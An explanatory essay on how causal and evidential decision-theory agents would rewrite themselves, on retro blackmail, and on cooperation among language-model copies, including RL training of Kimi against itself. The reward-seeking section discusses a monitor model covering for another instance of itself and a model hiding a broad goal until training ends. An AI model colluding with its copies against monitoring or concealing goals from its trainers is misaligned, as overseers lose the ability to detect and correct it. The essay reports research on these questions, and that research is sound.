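Some people doubt that a CDT agent would write a special rule for earlier predictions. In an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic pointed out that a good predictor who reads the code at 6:59 knows that the agent will rewrite itself at 7:00. If the successor took one box every time, the predictor would foresee that and fill the box. So the critic saw no reason for the agent to add "but use the old method if the prediction came before 7:00".

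Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent at 7:00 considers only what its rewrite will cause. The exception causes it to gain an extra $1,000 from the early predictor and costs it nothing. An agent that reasoned "but she knows I will change my code" would already be treating her prediction as dependent on its choice, so it would not be a CDT agent and would have taken one box without rewriting anything.

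The critic then traced the disagreement to how self-modification works, which the usual form of CDT leaves open. Yudkowsky's agent can specify what its successor will do in every situation. The critic had imagined an agent that picks a general method and leaves the details to the successor. Suppose the agent facing the two predictors above can only remain a CDT agent or become a plain one-boxer. Becoming a one-boxer gains $979,000 from the late predictor and gives up $1,000 from the early one, so the agent does it. The early predictor foresees this and fills her box, and the agent averages $1,980,000. The agent that could write the exception averaged $979,000 less because it had more control over its successor.

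In a similar discussion, another participant argued that a CDT agent would choose a plain FDT successor because that successor would end up with more resources. They later noticed they had assumed the predictor would make a new prediction about the successor. If she does, the rewrite affects her prediction, and the exception doesn't apply.

Everyone who follows a theory like FDT began as something else, if only as a child who had never heard of it. But two people who change for different reasons can end up running different procedures, though they may both say they adopted FDT. In Newcomb's problem, someone who comes to believe that predictions depend on their choice in the sense FDT requires will take one box no matter when the predictor made her prediction. Someone who changes only for the causal benefits will take both boxes if she made it before they changed.

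### What the rewrite can affect

When the agent rewrites itself at 7:00, it considers only what the rewrite will cause, so what matters is whether the rewrite affects a prediction, not when the prediction is made. Suppose a predictor saved a copy of the agent's code at 6:59 and uses it at 9:00 to predict what the successor will do. The rewrite has no effect on her prediction, even though she makes it afterward, so son-of-CDT takes both boxes. If a second predictor makes the same prediction at 9:00 by examining the successor itself, son-of-CDT takes one box from her.

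Distance can have the same effect as an old copy. Suppose a twin is so far away that no signal sent at 7:00 could reach it before it chooses. The twin chooses after the rewrite, but the rewrite can't affect its choice, so son-of-CDT defects.

| Other party | Can the rewrite affect it? | Son-of-CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor who examines the successor | yes | takes one box |
| Predictor who uses only the old code, before or after the rewrite | no | takes both boxes |
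| Twin copied from the successor | yes | cooperates |
| Twin copied from the old agent, even if it makes the same rewrite | no | defects |
| Twin too far away for any signal to reach it in time | no | defects |

The fourth row shows that son-of-CDT can ignore a logical correlate running exactly the same code. The twins made the same rewrite for the same reasons, and each is now a son-of-CDT that treats the other's choice as fixed.

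Son-of-CDT may often not know whether a predictor examined the old code or the new code. Let w be the probability that she examined the new code. Writing a successor that takes one box from her then has an expected gain of $980,000 × w and costs $1,000, so the agent does so if w is above about 0.1%. Suppose the agent instead plays a game with a twin in which each can pay 1 to give the other 2. If w is the probability that the twin was copied from the new version, w has to be above 1/2 for the agent to write a successor that pays. So an agent that is unsure when a predictor scanned it will usually write a successor that one-boxes, and even a predictor who used the old code may foresee this and fill her box. As with the choice between general methods, the agent can do better when it can't precisely apply the exception for predictors who used the old code.

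The commenter who suggested replacing clock time with causal dependence was not sure it was right, and based the suggestion on an intuitive picture of what CDT agents care about. Nobody seems to have worked out son-of-CDT in full detail. A comment on Carlsmith's essay gives another intuitive picture, in which a CDT agent acts as if it stops caring about each event that it can no longer influence. Rewriting itself prevents the agent from losing concern for more events, but doesn't restore the concern it has already lost.

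### Retro blackmail

An agent could try to avoid the problem by rewriting itself at the start of its existence, so that few predictions of its behavior come before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein constructed the *retro blackmail* problem to show that this doesn't work if someone has the agent's original code.

The first example is an ordinary case of blackmail. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher has built a computer virus that would crash the market, costing her and the system $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, the system can stop it only by paying her $100 million. She doesn't want to lose money, so she releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay. After the release, a CDT agent pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it turns itself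 into an agent that refuses to pay, and she doesn't release the virus.

In retro blackmail, the order of events is different:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original code.
2. The agent has an opportunity to rewrite itself, and both of them know this.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent will have turned itself into one that refuses, and decides whether to release the virus.
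4. If she releases it, the agent pays or refuses.

At step 2, the CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't change the researcher's copy of its original code. If r is the probability that she will release the virus, the agent expects to lose $150 million × r if it commits to refusing to pay, and $100 million × r if it doesn't. So it doesn't commit. The researcher foresees this from the original code, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent had been the kind that would commit, she would have foreseen that too and not released the virus, so the agent would have lost nothing.

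Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent might even pay to avoid the commitment. If it is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it would give up $49 million to remain able to pay the researcher $100 million, since losing $149 million in total is better than losing $150 million.

The example depends on the researcher using only the original code. Suppose the CDT agent is sure that its original code would lead her to release the virus, but that with probability v she will first check its current code and hold back if she finds that the agent would now refuse. Committing to refuse then costs the agent $150 million × (1 − v) on average, so it commits if v is above 1/3. It remains vulnerable to a researcher who is less likely to check.

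Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot leave a CDT agent to repair its own decision theory. The agent fixes the faults that CDT lets it recognize, but retro blackmail exploits one that it doesn't recognize, even in its first moment. They also consider a version of CDT that chooses policies instead of acts, like the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe. An agent using this version refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case without rewriting itself, but it still pays in the retro case because it treats a prediction based on old code as independent of its choice.

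Yudkowsky thinks that agents running logical decision theories such as FDT could exploit this weakness generally. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An FDT agent could refuse anything below $9.99. A CDT agent about to build a successor would take this refusal as fixed, so it would build one that offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. The FDT agent could foresee this, which gives it a reason to refuse lower offers.

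Critics of this argument asked how the FDT agent would know it was dealing with a CDT agent's successor. If the successor could hide its origin, or leave the FDT agent unsure of it, stubbornness would be risky. The FDT agent would also need some way to decide which agents count as successors. Some of the people who make AI systems may have reasoned causally, but it would be odd to treat every system they made as exploitable.

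### What an EDT agent would turn itself into

EDT agents also have reasons to rewrite themselves. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can perfectly predict the agent's actions learns whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this.

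Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. It loses $100.2 million on average, because it almost always gets the message. An agent that refuses loses only $0.6 million, the average cost of the scandal. An EDT agent that foresaw this would therefore turn itself into one that refuses.

Finnveden asks what an EDT agent would turn itself into if nobody predicts or observes what anyone else chooses, as he assumes in his other examples. In his main example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor. The two successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10.

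Alice runs EDT. She can deploy a program that always defects, or a program U that chooses the act with the highest expected value under Alice's prior, conditional on U performing it. Bob has the same two options. If both deploy U, the two copies will almost certainly make the same choice. But Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's, and that Bob is equally likely to deploy either program.

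If Alice deploys U, it cooperates. From U's position, cooperating costs $1 and means that Bob's successor also cooperates if it is U, which has a probability of 1/2. So cooperating is worth $4. Defecting is worth nothing, because if U defects, so does any other U. Alice can therefore work out what each successor would earn for her:

| Alice's successor | Bob deployed U | Bob deployed a defector | Average |
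|---|---|---|---|
| **U, which cooperates** | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| **Defector** | $10 | $0 | $5 |

Alice deploys the defector, although U would be fully correlated with any U that Bob deployed.

Alice and U disagree about what defecting is worth. U thinks it is worth nothing because its own defection would be evidence that every U defects. But Alice deploying a defector is not evidence about what U does. If Bob has deployed U, his successor will cooperate anyway, and Alice's will collect $10. The correlation d between U's choice and that of Bob's successor is 1/2 (the chance that Bob deployed U), well above this game's threshold of 1/10. But what matters to Alice is the correlation between her choice of successor and what Bob's successor does, which is 0.

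If Alice and Bob are instead perfectly correlated when they choose, deploying U means Bob deploys it too, and Alice gets $9. Deploying a defector means Bob does the same, and she gets nothing. At intermediate levels of correlation, she deploys U if the d between their choices of successor is above 1/10.

Finnveden concludes that *son-of-EDT*, the successor an EDT agent would choose, helps the agents that its parent was correlated with when the parent chose it. It doesn't cooperate with others merely because its own choices correlate with theirs. For example, suppose Alice, an EDT agent, is choosing a successor at the same time as a colleague who reasons as she does. A stranger whose choices don't correlate with Alice's happens to deploy the same code as she does. Alice wants her successor to help her colleague's successor, because her choosing this is evidence that her colleague's successor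 will help hers. She doesn't want it to help the stranger's successor, even though that successor is an exact copy of her own.

So an EDT agent that can rewrite itself could easily gain new logical correlates, but it would not want its successor to use them. U runs updateless EDT, on the most natural interpretation of that theory, so Finnveden's argument implies that an EDT agent would not turn itself into an updateless one. He only suspects that the result holds generally, and he doesn't know exactly what algorithm son-of-EDT would run.

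The result also depends on ruling out prediction. Suppose the successors could read each other's code and U cooperated only with another U. Deploying U would then be worth $4.50 to Alice, and deploying a defector would be worth nothing, because her choice would affect what Bob's successor did. The programs in the previous section are in this situation.

### Whose correlations count

It isn't always clear who a parent's correlates are, because d can differ between two agents. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob thinks his is evidence about Carol's, and Carol thinks hers is evidence about Alice's, each with a d of 0.5. Each thinks their choice is no evidence about the remaining person's.

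Alice helps Carol, although she thinks her choice is evidence only about Bob's. Carol sees her own choice as evidence about Alice's, just as Alice sees hers as evidence about Bob's. So if Alice helps Carol, that is evidence that Bob will help Alice. Helping Carol costs Alice $1 and gains her $1.50 on average. If she helped Bob instead, that would be evidence that Bob will help Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice.

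A successor would therefore want to know which agents saw their own choices as evidence about its parent's choices. Suppose that each d of 0.5 reflects an even chance that the true value is 1 or 0, and that Alice can learn any one of the true values for 10 cents. Helping Carol without checking is worth 50 cents to Alice. If she checks whether Bob's choice really depends on hers, and helps only if it does, her plan is worth 15 cents, because Bob's matching plan sends her money less often. If she instead checks whether her own choice really depends on Carol's, her plan is worth 90 cents. Bob's matching plan is then to help Alice whenever his choice really depends on hers, the only cases in which her choice makes a difference to his.

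Finnveden finds this conclusion strange, because it seems to suggest that agents should act on their first guess about whom they can influence and never think about it again. When two agents have the same beliefs and options, the result is closer to common sense, and both will give up a little to find out whether they are similar enough to cooperate.

However, a successor should not use everything it knows when estimating these correlations. If it takes its parent's actual choice as given, no one else's choice can be evidence about the parent's, and every correlation becomes 0. This is the same screening-off problem that EDT agents with good self-knowledge can face. A successor can avoid it by using the parent's earlier uncertainty and any evidence unaffected by the parent's choice.

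### Are FDT and UDT stable?

Philosophers have discussed reflective stability under other names since at least 1982, when Brian Skyrms called a decision rule *self-recommending* if an agent following it would choose it. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that no rule could be self-recommending for every agent. An agent who expects to forget something useful, to care about different things later or to give in to temptation may have good reason to bind itself to another rule. He therefore considers only agents who expect to learn rationally, to keep their values and to follow their rule.

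Even then, CDT and EDT can fail. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent takes both, but before seeing them it would prefer a rule of always taking one. CDT can fail without any predictor or copy. In the Satan's Apple puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses 10. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so a CDT agent takes them all and ends up with −9. It would do better to adopt a rule of taking only the first 100.

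There is a short argument that a UDT agent would not rewrite itself. Any successor it could write would give some output for each possible input, so it would carry out some policy. The UDT agent has already compared all the policies and is carrying out the one that looked best from its prior. If only the policy affects the outcome, no successor could do better by the agent's own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares write more cautiously that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems".

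In one example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 from an agent who would otherwise lose $1,000,000, and she threatens only agents she expects to pay. An FDT agent would refuse. Even after receiving the blackmail letter, it wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because it reasons that if FDT led agents to make that switch, blackmailers would target them. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly threatening an agent who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than paying $1,000. If that chance is above 0.1%, the agent pays.

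These claims depend on what counts as a fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. An offer of $1,000,000 to anyone running CDT would be unfair in this sense, and an FDT agent would rewrite itself to get the money.

The definition of a fair problem is not yet precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how an agent acts, but the original agent can never avoid it, while a CDT agent might. Intuitively, this is unfair to the FDT agent, but nobody has found a general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one that is unfair to another.

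The argument also depends on an account of what would follow if the agent's algorithm produced a different output, and no one has given one yet. Until someone does, the stability of FDT and UDT is a plausible conjecture about theories that are not fully specified. The argument leaves out the resources that computation uses, too. A UDT agent that takes a year to compare all the policies might well replace itself with something faster.

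Finally, a UDT agent is stable only relative to the beliefs it uses to evaluate policies. Carlsmith finds it attractive to follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to from a position of greater ignorance, but he thinks it extremely unclear which position that should be and what policy it would favour. Two UDT agents with different priors could each be stable, seeing no reason to adopt the other's prior, and disagree about whether they are correlated.

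### Is stability evidence that a theory is correct?

Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a decision theory that would not recommend its own use can't be correct. A correct theory identifies exactly which options are rational, so if it implies that using it is irrational, then using it must be irrational. But it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gives the right answer, so the theory can't be correct.

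Pettigrew applies this test mainly to theories about risk and uncertainty, in problems where the agent's choice has no bearing on the state of the world. In that setting, a theory matters only through the options it leads an agent to choose, and his argument is convincing. In Newcomb's problem, however, being a certain kind of agent can itself bring a reward. A defender of CDT can therefore use Schwarz's distinction between the agent worth building and the act worth doing, and accept that a rational agent would build a successor that acts irrationally. Many utilitarians similarly hold that an act is right if it has the best consequences, but that people who constantly calculate consequences may bring about worse ones.

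Carlsmith, who rejects CDT for other reasons, agrees that an incentive to rewrite oneself proves little on its own. If a superintelligence paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, the belief could be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. He suggests that the argument might work if it were limited to fair problems, or to changes that are useful in a wide enough range of situations. But it is still hard to say which problems are fair, and the two sides disagree about whether Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

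A critic of CDT can reply that this position gives up a principle behind much of CDT's appeal, namely that an agent should never turn down money when doing so can't cause anything good. Son-of-CDT turns down the $1,000 when a predictor has scanned its new code, but it still does worse than FDT when she based her prediction on the old code. Those who care most about this principle can answer that it applies to individual choices and was never a reason to avoid making commitments.

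Whichever side is right, stability is not enough to make a theory correct. Pettigrew points out that a theory that permits every option also permits itself. Meacham gives a more realistic example, an agent that can irrevocably bind itself to future acts. Such an agent has no need to change its theory, and he finds that CDT and EDT both become self-recommending for it. But if a predictor made her prediction before a CDT agent of this kind was born, the agent still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. Son-of-CDT is also stable, but it is still open to retro blackmail.

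This also means that agents who keep improving themselves need not end up alike. Suppose someone copies a CDT agent and an EDT agent. Each agent and its twin then make the same changes to themselves until they see nothing left to improve, and play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Son-of-CDT defects, because the CDT agent's rewrite could not have affected its twin's. Son-of-EDT cooperates, because its parent's choice of successor was correlated with the twin's. Neither successor would see any reason to become like the other.

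## Does training AI models to cooperate make them correlates of one another?

Developers regularly replace a language model's decision procedure by training it, though the model doesn't choose its own successor. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how likely it is to write each possible next word. Every copy that runs on the new weights changes at the same time, so training is like the argument that reached both CDT twins, not like the engineer who rebuilt only one.

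Two copies of a model that read the same prompt are already correlates, because they have the same probability p of cooperating. Their choices can differ only because each copy samples at random. Training can change p for every copy, but any new correlates it creates must be models with different weights.

Suppose two companies each train a model until it cooperates 95% of the time, whoever its partner is. The two models make the same choice in 90.5% of their games. But for someone who knows both rates, d is 0, because neither model's choice is evidence about the other's. If both companies used the same training method, an observer who didn't know whether it worked could learn something about one model from the other. The method is an ordinary shared cause, and once the observer has tested both models, one model's choice is no longer evidence about the other's.

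### Habit and belief

After training, a model might cooperate out of habit in any game that resembles those where it was rewarded for cooperating. Or it might cooperate only because it predicts that its partner's choice will match its own. Both kinds of model cooperate with an exact copy, but they can treat other partners differently.

| Partner | Model that cooperates from habit | Model that cooperates when it expects a match |
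|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | cooperates |
| Different model | cooperates | cooperates if it thinks d is above 1/2 |
| Copy with further training, which the model knows about | cooperates | cooperates if it thinks the training left d above 1/2 |
| Copy with further training, which the model doesn't know about | cooperates | cooperates |

In the last case, a model that relies on matching can lose. If a developer trains one copy to defect and the prompt still describes it as "another instance of this model", the original cooperates and gets −1. Even a model that knows about the training has to judge whether it changed the copy's choice. Extra training in French grammar probably doesn't affect that choice, but a few dozen rounds of prisoner's dilemmas might reverse it. Either kind of training could leave the weights almost unchanged, so similar weights don't reliably indicate a similar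 choice.

A model with a habit of cooperating can lose to anyone who defects, but two such models get 1 each by cooperating, even if their choices are independent. Developers can therefore get the benefits of cooperation between models without making them correlates of one another.

One way to tell the two kinds of model apart is to change what a model is told about its partner and see whether its choice changes.

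### Models that are told how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the two players were. The score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each level. In the main experiment, the score was a number written into the prompt and was not based on any measurement.

| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rises |
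|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | always defects at 0%, then switches sharply to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | the same, but with a gradual switch |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-5.4-mini | defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

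The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their cooperation was not a general habit, because every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

The score at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on how it interprets the score. If it takes 70% to mean a 70% chance that its partner makes the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise defects, then cooperating is better above 50% with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used here. If it instead assumes that the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, a score of X gives a d of 2X − 1, and cooperating is better only above 75%. Most of the models made the first assumption in their written reasoning, and a few answers used the second. A switch at 60% to 80% is roughly what a mixture of the two would produce, perhaps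 with some caution added.

The researchers also used another model to check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing its own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level of similarity. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it, though their written reasoning may not have produced their choices.

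None of this shows that the models can detect a real correlation. The researchers changed the similarity score in the prompt but kept the same models, so the actual relationship between the players stayed the same. Their choices still went from one extreme to the other. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

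The researchers also told models that the score came from comparing the players' random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score doesn't predict how either player will choose, but Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more when it was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. People may make a similar mistake. The researchers cite a 2004 psychology study that found people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

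In a further experiment, five of the models played each other after seeing similarity scores based on their real answers to test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models seldom gave the same answers. When they saw scores based on this low rate of agreement, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2. The researchers then had each model read another's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judge how similar the two models were. These ratings were much higher, and when they were used as the scores, the same models averaged 1.62 points.

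A high score can still be somewhat self-fulfilling. If both players see 90% and both cooperate above 70%, they make the same choice, and the score is a shared cause of both choices. But each player already knows the score, which screens off the correlation, so neither learns anything more about the other by choosing. And a model that trusts a score of 100% gets the worst payoff if its partner is GPT-5.4-mini, which defects at every score level.

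According to the same paper, Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether the two were the same model. Shared reasoning is the right thing to look for, because a copy with further training can reason differently and a different model can reason the same way. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) had models infer similarity from records of earlier interactions. These records are at least evidence about the partner, but they could look the same whether the partner cooperates from habit or because it expects the other player to do the same.

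### Training a model against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, describes what happened when researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games against itself. They used *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model produces many answers and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

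The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the haikus mention a river. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

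At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. The training then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

This method favours defection even though all 16 answers come from copies. Take the usual game, where a player pays 1 to give the other 2, and suppose that k of the n answers in a group cooperate:

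- A defector gets 2 points from each of the k cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, for a total of 2k.
- A cooperator gets 1 point from each of the other k − 1 cooperators and loses 1 to each of the n − k defectors, for a total of 2k − n − 1.

The defector's total is higher by n + 1, whatever k is. In a group of 16, this is 17/15, or about 1.13 points per game. If 15 answers cooperate and one defects, the defector averages 2 points and the cooperators average 0.87, so the training makes defection more likely.

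The correlation between Kimi's copies can't affect which answers the training favours. Every answer in a group comes from the same p, so comparing answers within a group holds that shared cause fixed. A CDT agent makes the same comparison when it treats its twin's choice as fixed.

The training has no effect when all 16 answers in a group are the same, because none scores above or below the average. A model that always cooperated would therefore never change. But a model that cooperates 99% of the time defects at least once in about 15% of its groups, and the training reinforces each defection.

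The average score in this game equals p, so it falls to 0 as the model learns to defect. A commenter on the post compared this to brain damage, since training is supposed to raise a model's score. Others replied that the final model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. They compared the model to a chess program that wins less often against itself because its opponent has improved too.

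The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its behaviour stopped changing. They published one answer to the stallholder prompt from the first step and one from the last. In the first answer, Kimi reasons at length that it is in effect choosing for both stalls, and holds its price. In the last, it still notes that the other stallholder is an identical model that reasons the same way, but concludes that both will slash their prices because slashing is the dominant strategy.

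### What Kimi said about decision theory

The training rewarded only choices in games, but it also changed Kimi's stated views. The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. When it named another theory, it usually chose FDT, UDT or something similar, and seldom EDT.

They also used 130 questions from DTBench, a question set that measures which decision theory a model's answers favour. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. On balance, the training reversed about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

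Most of the 24 questions involve situations somewhat like the training. Three are prisoner's dilemmas against copies, seven involve a predictor, eight involve several parties and three are stag hunts, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do. Only three are abstract, and the two answers that moved toward EDT were also to abstract questions. So DTBench shows that the change spread to other games and predictors, but the evidence that it reached abstract questions comes mainly from asking Kimi directly which theory is correct.

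The size of the apparent change also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when they asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. After training, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi never answered yes in 20 samples, either before or after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have prompted Kimi to draw on the arguments for cooperating. One commenter doubts that such questions reveal a single preference, because a model may give the answer it predicts the user wants.

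The training therefore did more than teach Kimi to defect in 32 prompts, but this doesn't show that Kimi adopted CDT in the strict sense, as the process that produces its choices in general. Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that Kimi had learned from its original training texts to associate defection with CDT. Rewarding defection might then strengthen everything associated with it, including praise for the theory.

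The researchers describe their result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They simplified the games and chose a scoring method that would produce the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic training might push models toward CDT more weakly and less consistently, though models could receive far more of that training. Companies might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

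The result is also harder to interpret because in some prompts the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 10 instead of 2. If all copies cooperate with the same probability p, each copy's average payoff is 9p − 8p², which is highest when p is 9/16. So even an agent choosing one policy for all its copies would want them to defect about 44% of the time. Some defection in these prompts is compatible with FDT, but always defecting is not.

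### Why ordinary reinforcement learning leads to defection

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that a large class of learning agents behaves this way. They studied situations where the reward depends on both the agent's act and its *policy* (the probability that it takes each act). In one of their examples, careful driving may be the better choice for a self-driving car on any given day, but if other drivers learn that the car is always careful, they start cutting in front of it.

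The agents in the theorem estimate the reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If an agent's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act the agent might take under the policy has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing, and the other box always contains 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. One-boxing is therefore worth 10p on average, and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, but this policy isn't ratifiable because the agent would gain 5 by taking both boxes once. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which gets the agent 5, and this is the only policy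 that an agent that keeps experimenting can settle on.

A policy shared by two players in a symmetric game is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by changing its own choice while the other's policy stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets this condition. Training against copies can also lead to a poor outcome when the players have identical interests. Suppose each player gets 2 if both choose the first of two options, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing the second option is ratifiable too, so learning agents can get stuck on it.

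The theorem doesn't strictly cover Kimi, because the researchers adjusted the probabilities of its answers directly instead of having it estimate the value of each act. But their scoring argument gives the same result for this method. A model trained to defect also started to endorse CDT, which the theorem did not predict.

Bell and colleagues note an exception. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even if the agent randomizes, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learning agent. One-boxing then earns more whenever the agent tries it, so the agent learns to one-box. The result therefore depends on whether the predictor knows only the probabilities or also how the random choice will turn out.

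### Models that seek reward

The post about Kimi also cites an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research that reward-seeking models are likely to behave as CDT recommends. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen describes a model that seeks a high reward on its current *episode*, which he defines as the set of actions that share a reward with its current action. Two copies that receive separate rewards are in different episodes, even if they work on the same project.

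A reward-seeking model has no direct interest in how its copies do. Mallen gives the example of a model that monitors another instance of itself for misbehaviour. He thinks the monitor probably wouldn't cover for the other instance, because doing so would risk its own reward and gain it nothing. If so, reward-seeking would make some safety measures work better.

But a model can care only about its own reward without following CDT, since a selfish EDT agent also cooperates with its copy if d is high enough. Selfish goals create the prisoner's dilemma, but the model's decision theory determines whether it cooperates. The conclusion that reward-seekers will act like CDT agents also depends on the point that training reinforces choices which earn more with the copies' behaviour held fixed. A model that seeks whatever training reinforces would then do best to hold the copies' behaviour fixed in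 its own reasoning.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), to which Mallen contributed, considers models with a broader goal, such as a high reward for every instance that shares their weights. These models have a third reason to cooperate with a copy, besides habit and the expectation that it will choose as they do. Like the caring CDT agent that Schwarz would build, a model that values its copy's points as much as its own cooperates whatever the copy does. A model that cares only about instances with exactly its own weights would lose this reason to cooperate with a copy that had been trained further, while one that cares about every model with the same name would keep it.

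The post suggests that models may start with a broad goal like this because their training texts refer to an AI system by a single name, as if it were one individual. Reinforcement learning can then narrow the goal. For example, when several instances work on the same code and each is rewarded for its own part, an instance that neglects its part to help another receives less reward. Over time, this favours models whose goals cover only their own episode. A model with a broad goal might also learn to hide it until training is over.

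The post gives a 55% chance that near-future models that seek reward will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will have a broader goal and protect it during training, and a 20% chance that they will have a broader goal but not protect it. The lead author calls these numbers tentative, and they depend partly on how often companies train models in settings where episodes interact.

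### Rewards that would favour cooperation

The simplest change is to reward each player for their combined points. In the usual game, the total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the total whatever the other player does, so training makes cooperation more likely. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one participant thought companies probably already do something similar when they train a model to work with subordinate copies of itself.

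This doesn't work for every set of payoffs. In the prompts where a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, the two players' combined payoff is 9 if one defects and only 2 if both cooperate. A team reward would lead the model to cooperate 9/16 of the time, the same rate an agent choosing for all its copies would want.

A team reward also favours cooperation between players that have nothing in common. A model trained on it could learn a habit of cooperating, or learn to value its partner's points, without considering whether their choices match. Its cooperation with a copy would then not be evidence that it was responding to a correlation.

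Training can use the correlation between copies if it compares different sets of weights. Suppose a developer makes two slightly altered versions of a model, one cooperating 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each plays only against its own copies, and the developer keeps the version with the higher average score. In the usual game, that average equals the version's probability of cooperating, p, so the developer keeps the first version, which scores 0.9 to the second's 0.1. Commenters on the Kimi experiment pointed to *evolution strategies*, a training method that works roughly this way. One added that similar selection could occur between model families if people come to use the models whose copies work well together. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this would outweigh the pressure toward defection within each model's training.

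A different training method could use the exception that Bell and colleagues noted. Two copies that choose their words with the same random numbers will write identical answers to the same prompt. If training scored each answer against such a partner, cooperating would always earn 1 and defecting 0, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour cooperation. But most copies in use draw their random numbers separately, so a model trained this way might act as if its copies match it more closely than they do.

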